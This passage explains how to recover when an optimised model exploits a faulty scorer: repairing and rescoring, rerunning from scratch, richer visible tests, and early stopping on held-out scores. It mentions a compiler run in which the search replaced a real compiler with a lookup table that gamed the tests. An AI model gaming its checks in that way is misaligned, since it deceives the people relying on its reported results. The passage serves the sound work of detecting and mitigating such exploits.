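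Once the scorer is repaired, rescoring the stored outputs takes little compute and shows how many depended on the fault. The optimisation should then be rerun from the original model and an empty population, because the old adapter and archive still contain the exploit. The fix should be made in the scorer, and Google's experience is a good reason not to penalise what the model writes in its reasoning.

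A repaired scorer can have other faults, and rerunning the optimisation may use up a second evaluation budget. Better tests don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 to 9 points for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. They suggest that richer tests help when the model can do the task and lacked only the signal.

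If no one can repair the scorer, the user can stop early and keep the output from the point where the held-out score peaked. In the compiler run, that would have meant keeping the real compiler instead of the table. Once the held-out score has been used to choose the stopping point, it is no longer independent, so an unbiased final figure needs a third set of tests. Stopping early also gives up any real improvement that would have come later, and it doesn't protect against an exploit that the search finds in its first few steps.
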